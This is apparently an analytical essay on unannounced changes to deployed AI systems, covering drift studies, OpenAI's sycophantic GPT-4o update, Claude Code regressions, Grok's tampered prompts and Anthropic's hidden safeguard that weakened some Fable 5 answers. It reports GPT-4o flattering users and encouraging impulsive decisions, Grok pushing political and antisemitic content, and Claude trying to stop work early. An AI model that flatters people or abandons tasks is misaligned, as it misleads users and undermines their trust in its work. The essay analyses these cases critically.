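Even an up-to-date API alias may not behave like the ChatGPT app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". But the app can still have a different system prompt, tools or safety filters.

In the most thorough of these studies, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models almost every day from July to November, using over 12,000 questions. They used aliases for most models and fixed snapshots for at least two Claude models. They set the temperature to 0 for the models without internet access. Some questions were about the campaign, while others, such as those about how the election process works, had answers that shouldn't depend on the news.

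The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far it was from that model's average answer. Most of the movement was irregular, but three lasting shifts occurred, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o, whose alias moved to a newer snapshot at that time. The researchers couldn't explain the other two. The changes were often mild, such as different wording when a model declined to predict the vote. The method can detect that answers changed, but it can't meaningfully measure how much they changed or whether they got better or worse.

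*Changing Tunes*, another study of political answers, put 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. It found that the answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right. The shifts often coincided with the release of a new version, so many of them may have had a public explanation. Most research on political bias still tests a single version once, according to Aksoy, Weber and colleagues in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*.

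*Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026, PLOS One) appears to have a stronger design. Wiese registered the plan in advance and sent 240 prompts to three models through their APIs every week for ten weeks. The prompts covered six areas, including coding, and three people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. One model stayed stable, one improved steadily, and one got worse in the middle of the study, with a large decline of 0.85 standard deviations in the seventh week.

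Three problems weaken this result as evidence. Wiese doesn't name the models, so nobody can compare the decline with a company's release notes or tell whether the names were aliases or snapshots. Some of the numbers are also puzzling. For example, the study reports that 1% of one model's answers to safety prompts in a given week were unsafe, but with only 40 such prompts, 1% is less than one answer. Several of its citations also have little to do with the claims they are meant to support.

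### When the snapshot stays the same

Testing a dated snapshot should remove the most obvious cause of change, an update to the model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. Its score averaged 0.63 out of 1 over 6,930 answers, with no significant trend. They found daily and weekly cycles, which they estimate accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average scores. They suggest that providers might use cheaper methods when traffic is heavy, but they didn't test this.

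The cycles may be partly or entirely chance. Tschisgale and Wulff tested almost 90 frequencies, each at a threshold that random data would pass 5% of the time. About four should have passed by chance, and they found six. Chance could also account for nearly all of the variation in the scores. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 (0.26² ÷ 10) if the model never changed. The published figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069. The lack of a long-term trend seems better supported than the cycles, although it applies to only one question.

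In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers had an agent adapt its preferences in response to another model's judgments and measured how closely the two were linked. With the same snapshot, the score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

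That conclusion is too strong. The gap is far too big to be random, but eight runs in June don't show what differed between June and May. A result of exactly 0 every time could also come from a fault in the experiment's software, for example if it could no longer read the model's answers. The researchers confirmed that they had used the same procedure and snapshot name, which makes such a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

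### Finding the cause

The shift that Cen and colleagues saw on 3 September illustrates the difficulty. It appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which they used a fixed snapshot. Rival companies seldom update their models on the same day, so something in the researchers' setup may be a likelier cause, especially as the Perplexity model in the study also changed on that date. But they don't report any other change to their setup, and they suggest that companies may have adjusted safeguards in response to political events.

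As a control, researchers could run the same test on an open-weight model on their own computer. Nobody else can update that model, so if its answers shifted on the same day as the deployed model's, the cause would probably be in the test. Tschisgale and Wulff propose a similar comparison to find out whether heavy traffic on a provider's servers affects performance.

Asking each model the same questions is also an important control. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT in four countries. Among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 for health questions, evaluators flagged 19.0% of the conversations with GPT-5 as unsafe and 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1. These conversations are closer to real use than an exam is, but people may have asked riskier questions later. The researchers therefore claim only that the risk did not fall as OpenAI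 upgraded ChatGPT.

Researchers also need to know how sensitive their test is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that none of the earlier studies it discusses, including those by Chen and Kirgis, reports the smallest change it could detect. For example, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% four times out of five would take about 430 independent questions on each date. A study with 50 or 60 questions can find no significant change even if the model has become noticeably worse.

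With better controls, researchers can establish that the served system changed, but they can seldom tell from the answers alone whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter was responsible. Cen and colleagues could explain the October shift because OpenAI had given the two snapshots different names, so they could match the date of the shift to the date the alias moved. For an unannounced change, there may be no such record outside the company.

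## What happened in the known cases, and who noticed?

Companies sometimes publish their own accounts afterwards, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each done for changes to their live systems that went wrong. These accounts provide dates and technical details, but they are weaker evidence about the companies' motives, which outsiders cannot check.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was caused by how the model's weights were trained.

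OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

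An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user ratings. If only the main signal counts, training reinforces the candid answer. If the main signal makes up 70% of the total and user ratings 30%, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training reinforces the flattering answer.

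OpenAI doesn't blame the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback alone. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The internal tests mostly looked good. OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, and none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But it judged that trial by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial was likely to miss the same problem as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called this the biggest mistake, because the company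 trusted its metrics over the people who had talked to the model.

The rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users could have encountered at least three different systems: the old version, the new one, and the new one with a different system prompt.

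OpenAI had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said mainly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a detailed account on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began, and promised there to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed; its note about GPT-5.2's reasoning levels, for example, came late.

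### Bugs that affected a few requests

Anthropic's quality problems in August and September 2025 came from infrastructure bugs, not from a decision to trade quality for something else. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, describes two of the bugs. One degraded the answers to "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. Its technical postmortem, published on 17 September, covered three bugs.

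A bug that affects a small percentage of requests can still leave many customers dissatisfied. If a bug spoils 1% of requests at random, someone who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. An evaluation with 1,000 questions would lose about ten correct answers at most, or one percentage point, which is easy to attribute to chance. This is a plausible reason internal tests missed the bugs, though the incident report doesn't explain why they did.

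Anthropic said detailed reports from users helped it find the bugs. It described the bugs publicly on 9 September, 35 days after the first one appeared and a few days after fixing both. It also wrote that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. The bugs affected the API as well as Anthropic's own apps, so a business using the API could have received worse answers without changing its own software.

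### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is software that lets a Claude model read and edit files and run commands. In March and April 2026, many developers complained that it had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. This time the API was unaffected.

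On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged that loss acceptable. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed with the default. On 7 April Anthropic reversed its decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

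The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to why it made a particular edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a long enough pause, the server discards the cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. By mistake, the harness then deleted it again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

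This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the employees who use Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Afterwards it reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. When given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

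The third change came on 16 April with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

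Many users suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on 16 April that Anthropic denied this. A week later, the company acknowledged in a statement to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but still attributed the problems to specific technical causes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). The available evidence can't settle the question, because lowering the model's effort would save computing power as well as serve the company's stated purpose.

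### Was the lower effort setting a silent change?

Anthropic did announce the first change. It says a dialog in the program explained the reasons, and its changelog supports the claim that users got notice. In the entry for 4 March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, who could change this at any time. A version released the next day displayed the current effort level beside the program's logo.

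The notice was not very informative, though. It described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" but omitted that Anthropic's tests had found it slightly less capable. It also listed only one model and two plans. The postmortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too, and when Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the changelog listed Enterprise and API customers among those who had been on medium.

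The changelog also contradicts the postmortem about when the change ended. The 7 April entry restores high effort for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users, but doesn't mention individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. They got it back in version 2.1.117, according to Anthropic's release notes. According to the postmortem, the previous version had already resolved all three issues by 20 April. The lower default therefore lasted more than 47 days for Max subscribers, not 34. From 16 to 20 April, they had both the lower effort and the new length limit.

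The postmortem doesn't mention any notice in the program for the other two changes. Anthropic could have announced the length limit, but it couldn't have announced the deletion bug before finding it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who objected that companies publish benchmark results obtained with one system prompt and then replace the prompt without telling users.

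Much of the anger was about Anthropic's response to the complaints. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives then said the company had made changes to reduce delays and save tokens, and that the changelog had covered them. Both claims were partly true, but they left out the bug, which Anthropic had fixed on 10 April and described in detail nearly two weeks later. Some users told one another that they felt "gaslit". A developer who had read the March notice, set the effort back to high and still got poor results had good reason to suspect another cause.

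### What one developer's logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from an analysis that Stella Laurenzo posted on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connected the account with her job at the chipmaker. People usually call the analysis hers, but the logs belonged to another developer, Ben Vanik, who had Claude analyze them and write the report. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. It found that Claude Code had begun to edit files with much less preparation:

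| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Between 5 and 12 March, the text of the model's reasoning disappeared from the logs. Each block of reasoning still had a signature, a string of characters whose length closely followed the length of the reasoning (the correlation was 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature). From these signatures, the report estimates that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

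Most of the decline came before any of the three changes that Anthropic's postmortem lists as causes. In the week of 23 February, Claude Code was already reading only 3.2 files per edit, about three quarters of the way through its fall from 6.6 to 2.0. InfoQ concluded that the symptoms align closely with the three causes. A lower default from 4 March could explain shorter reasoning and hastier edits after that date. The deletion bug could explain forgetfulness, but the logs cover only its first week, and they end two weeks before the length limit began.

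Something else must therefore have contributed in February, and there are several possible explanations. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the early figures may partly describe an older model. They also come from a small sample. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total, the first period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in March, across ten projects, though the decline began before this increase.

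Another possibility is a fault that the postmortem doesn't list. In a Hacker News discussion, Claude Code's head, Boris Cherny (bcherny), examined five transcripts from another user whose sessions had all requested high effort. Claude Code's adaptive thinking feature let the model decide how much to reason at each turn. The model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suggested turning the feature off while the company investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another soon reported equally poor results with it off.

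The evidence doesn't support some of the report's other findings. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik seems to have written it because of those incidents, so it could hardly have caught earlier ones. The report also suggests that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning according to how busy its servers were. Its evidence is that, after 8 March, the median signature length varied 8.8-fold across the hours of the day, up from 2.6-fold before. But the hour with the longest median, 1 a.m., had only 13 samples, and the next longest had 50. Without those two hours, the variation after 8 March was also 2.6-fold.

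Outside measurements of the decline vary widely. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is weak evidence about whether Claude Code got worse in March. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the effect of the length limit on one evaluation. Losing earlier reasoning could do far more damage in a long session than a short test would show.

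The logs are good evidence that one developer's experience changed, and the postmortem confirms that Anthropic had made harmful changes during part of that time. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, fairly concluded that the complaints were grounded in real problems in the harness. But the postmortem doesn't confirm that Anthropic had been cutting the model's reasoning since February.

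### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast's account had asked it about a player's statistics.

Gizmodo reported that xAI explained the incident on Thursday night, saying that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or give a motive. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Good tests would therefore not have helped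 unless xAI had also made them impossible to skip. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unauthorized change.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see each edit. Publishing them made a later change visible. Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend, the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

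Musk first said on 9 July that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. xAI later blamed a code update separate from the published prompt edit, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said the update, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had accidentally given Grok outdated instructions about how to interpret people's posts. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. If this account is right, someone who followed every edit to the published prompt could still have missed the instructions that caused Grok's behavior.

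A week later, xAI dealt with two more problems in the newer Grok 4 (Willison, 2025). When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and repeated it. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the edits. The surname problem is unusual because the meme came from outside the company. A model that searches the web can start giving a different answer even when its provider has not changed anything.

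### How long the changes lasted

The table counts days from the start of each change. An explanation here means a statement that gave a cause, not one that only acknowledged complaints.

| Change | Part that changed | Provider's reason | Why tests missed it | Who noticed | Days to repair | Days to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 24 April 2025 | Weights | Better use of feedback, memory and new data | No test for sycophancy before release | Some testers, then users and OpenAI's monitoring | 5 (partial fix after 3) | 8 for the full account |
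| Claude, 5 August 2025 | Infrastructure | None (bug) | Not stated; few requests affected | Users | 30 | 35; postmortem after 43 |
| Claude, 26 August 2025 | Infrastructure | None (bug) | Not stated | Users | 10 | 14; postmortem after 22 |
| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Tests found a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Users | 34; over 47 for Max plan | 0 for the notice; 50 for the postmortem |
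| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Harness | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Only in sessions idle for an hour | Users | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | System prompt | Shorter answers | Too narrow a set of evaluations | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 | 7 |
| Grok, 14 May 2025 | System prompt | None (unauthorized) | Someone bypassed the review | Users of X | Less than 1 | Less than 2 |
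| Grok, 7 July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | None given for the update | Not stated | Users of X | Less than 1 (disabled) | 2 for Musk's first post; full account later |

Only the GPT-4o update involved new training. Companies tend to test a new model more thoroughly than a new line in a prompt, and Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The tests that did exist often measured the wrong thing or used conditions that most users didn't share. For instance, many Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

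Providers repaired the conspicuous changes fastest. Anyone on X could see that something was wrong when an answer about baseball mentioned South Africa, and the new GPT-4o reached everyone within two days. The bugs that took weeks to fix affected only some requests or sessions. In Claude Code the changes also overlapped, so from 26 March to 7 April some people had low effort, some had the deletion bug, some had both and others had neither. Anthropic says that this looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" and that early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The length limit lasted only four days, but by then the company was already looking for causes.

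Eight changes are too few to establish a rule, and people can notice a change only if they are watching. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who worried about Claude Code handing tasks to a smaller model. The user wrote that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation, but in an automated pipeline it may not show until three tasks later.

A quick fix also doesn't correct the work people did before it. Someone who used Claude Code in a long session on 1 April may still have faulty code from that session, and needs the dates and affected versions to know what to recheck. The deletion bug was fixed on 10 April, but users didn't get the dates until 23 April. The first GPT-4o post, the Claude Code responses and Musk's remark about Grok were each the earliest and least complete explanation of their case, so users who relied on them could have looked for the wrong problem.

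### The cases nobody can list

These cases are a biased sample, because somebody had to notice each change and the company had to admit it. Flattery and talk of genocide are easy to notice, but an update that made a model slightly worse at spotting tax errors might never be noticed, and so never appear in the table. Companies that publish postmortems will also look worse than those that don't. Anthropic accounts for five of the eight rows partly because it wrote up each fault separately. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes, none of them confirmed, which suggests how many more cases there may be.

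Complaints alone can't show that a model has changed, since people also complain when nothing has changed. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected Reddit posts from one week in August 2026. Users wrote that Perplexity's answers had become shorter, that DeepSeek was worse through some providers and that Claude had turned terse. Any of these could be a real change, but the users were reporting impressions rather than test results and couldn't rule out chance. The collection also includes complaints about higher prices and tighter usage limits, which don't concern the quality of the answers.

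The clearest confirmed case from the second half of 2026 is the three-day image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic now documents the default effort level, one of the settings that caused the trouble in March. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model's default is medium. Developers can read this before they move to Opus 5.5, whereas in March the default changed for people already using Opus 4.6.

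## Is a provider ever justified in hiding a change?

The faults in Claude Code were either mistakes or trade-offs that Anthropic was willing to announce. In June 2026, however, the company deliberately weakened some answers from a new model, Claude Fable 5, and hid this from the people who received them. This was a concealed change, meaning one that a provider deliberately hides at the point of use, even if a document mentions it.

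### What Anthropic did to Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but adds extra safeguards. Most of these are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would know whenever this happened.

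The system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and safety, described one more safeguard, which applied to requests about frontier LLM development. This means work on the most advanced language models, such as designing chips for them or building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

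Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but the AI blogger thezvi reproduced the original in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The original passage gave three examples of how the safeguard might work. Prompt modification alters the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often added to the original ones.

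Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. The safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests if they sent an average amount of traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1), or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, also objected. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as the others did. It revised the system card on 11 June. Bike4Mind's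 *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, so the hidden version probably affected users for no more than three days.

### What the press got wrong

News reports differ on which requests Anthropic targeted. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation, but the original system card and Anthropic's statement of 10 June both described them as being for frontier LLM development. The system card listed distillation separately, among the areas where users would see a fallback. Distillation and frontier LLM development are easy to confuse because a rival company might do both, but a person can ask for help with a training system without copying any of Claude's outputs.

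Reports also differ on what happened to the answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* likewise described a quiet rerouting. The replacement policy does reroute requests, but openly. Under the original policy, Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answer. Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5 ruled out a fallback to another model, and the revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the earlier policy modified the model's capabilities while the model was running. Goldman's account, in which the model still answers but holds something back, was the accurate one.

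If a provider swaps one model for another, someone who checks the log may see the second model's name. Under Anthropic's original design, the name Fable 5 would have been correct, so checking it would not have revealed the change.

### How OpenAI rerouted conversations

OpenAI had already moved users to other models without clear notice in two cases. One was ChatGPT's safety router, which silently passed emotional messages to a stricter model. In a September 2025 blog post, OpenAI had presented the router as a safeguard for users in acute distress. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it covered sensitive and emotional topics more generally. By then, The Decoder reported, users had identified a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. One user's technical review found that this model often received harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's persona. OpenAI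 had therefore disclosed the general idea, but its description was narrower than the practice.

The other case involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity, and OpenAI monitored requests for suspicious activity. On 12 February, a subscriber wrote in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026) that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different that afternoon. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. By the subscriber's next report, after an identity check, GPT-5.3-Codex was back. A bug had apparently caused OpenAI's monitoring to flag some people who had done nothing suspicious.

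The subscriber said the switch came without notice, but one report can't show whether others saw a notice or how many people the switch affected. The correct model at least appeared in the log.

| Case | What the user received | Notice with the answer | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Answer from a stricter model | None | By asking the chatbot |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Answer from an older model | None, according to one user | From the program's logs |
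| Fable 5, original design | Weakened answer from the same model | None | No direct way |
| Fable 5, revised design | Answer from Opus 4.8 in the apps; a refusal in the API, unless the developer sets up a fallback | Yes, with the name of the model or the reason for the refusal | From the notice |

OpenAI at least had an obvious reason for discretion in the ChatGPT case, because someone in distress might feel rejected if a warning appeared mid-conversation. But a small label under the answer could have named the model without interrupting anyone. The label would also have let people whose messages were harmless complain about a specific mistake.

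### The argument that hidden safeguards are more precise

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic defended its original choice on practical grounds. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model sooner and with very few false positives (harmless requests treated as harmful).

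Secrecy might help protect innocent users from unnecessary restrictions. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. If nobody can see when the provider intervenes, it might do so only for scores above 95, which few harmless requests reach. If everyone can see, people with bad intentions may learn to stay just below the limit. The provider may then have to lower it to 70, which would catch more of them but also more students and ordinary engineers.

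The argument is sound as far as it goes, and even thezvi, who condemned the policy, accepted it. But thezvi thought Anthropic had weighed the wrong harm. Suppose a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, while a visible one would affect 0.3%. In a million requests, hiding it spares 2,700 from a fallback. But if people worry about hidden interference in 3% of their requests, they can't fully trust 30,000 answers. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many people worried. Still, users who did worry couldn't find out whether their requests were among the 0.03%. Many claimed on social media that the true rate must be higher, but they couldn't check that either.

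Later events also weaken Anthropic's argument. The company had said that a robust visible safeguard would take time, yet it announced one a day after the release. It warned of more false positives while it improved the classifiers, so the quick replacement may have been crude. By September, however, frontier LLM development was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. This ranking is only relative to categories such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks, so it doesn't show that the visible version is as precise as the hidden one was. But it suggests that any loss of precision was temporary, or small enough for Anthropic to accept.

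Anthropic's treatment of more dangerous subjects is even harder to reconcile with the argument. If probing were a decisive reason for secrecy, it should have applied most strongly to biological weapons and cyberattacks, where one successful evasion could do enormous damage. Yet Fable 5's safeguards in those areas were visible from the start. Anthropic tested the cybersecurity ones with its own staff and outside experts, and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Visible safeguards can therefore be strong, and if they need more preparation, that is a reason to prepare them before the release.

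A hidden safeguard may also work worst against the people it is meant to stop. A large rival lab can test the code it gets by measuring how fast it trains a model, while a graduate student with a small budget is more likely to assume that a mediocre answer is the best one available.

### What a weakened answer costs

A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it, not knowing to look elsewhere as they would after a refusal. An engineer might ask Fable 5 how to speed up a training run, receive a slow method and conclude that nothing faster exists. The engineer could spend weeks using that method, and would also wrongly believe that the model is poor at this kind of work.

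The original passage gave no estimate of how much worse the affected answers would be. Anthropic expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond the intended one, and wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully. The revised system card adds that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress, and the version it launched did not increase them. The prototypes show that tampering with a running model can have side effects beyond the intended loss of ability, but they aren't evidence that users of the released version encountered any.

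Concealment also makes a model harder to evaluate. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Anthropic could explain why Fable 5's score was lower than Mythos 5's, because 20.9% of Fable 5's trials had triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Anyone who repeats the test can count these fallbacks. If the safeguard were hidden, an outside tester would see only the lower score and might conclude that the model itself was less capable.

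The error would be most serious in tests of whether a model can speed up AI research. Safety researchers watch this ability closely, and the hidden safeguard was designed to reduce it. A researcher with access only to Fable 5 could have reported that the model was less capable, and so less worrying, than it was. Anthropic's own tests of this ability were probably unaffected because they used Mythos 5 without the safeguards. No outside evaluation is known to have gone wrong during the few days that the version with the hidden safeguard was available.

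The effect on trust was easier to see. In the Interconnects article, Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his work on building models. When Anthropic reversed the policy, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would prevent academic research. The timing didn't help, since Anthropic had admitted only weeks earlier that it had accidentally made Claude Code worse. Users who know that a company has weakened some answers on purpose have reason to suspect that any ordinary bug is deliberate too.

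One reasonable objection is that all AI companies do something similar. As thezvi points out, they train their models to avoid sexual or violent material, for example, and users can't see everything this training suppresses. The line between shaping a model and concealing a change is blurry. But a model trained to avoid violence usually declines or changes the subject, so the user can tell that something is missing, whereas Fable 5's safeguard was supposed to give an answer that looked complete.

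### Safety or competition?

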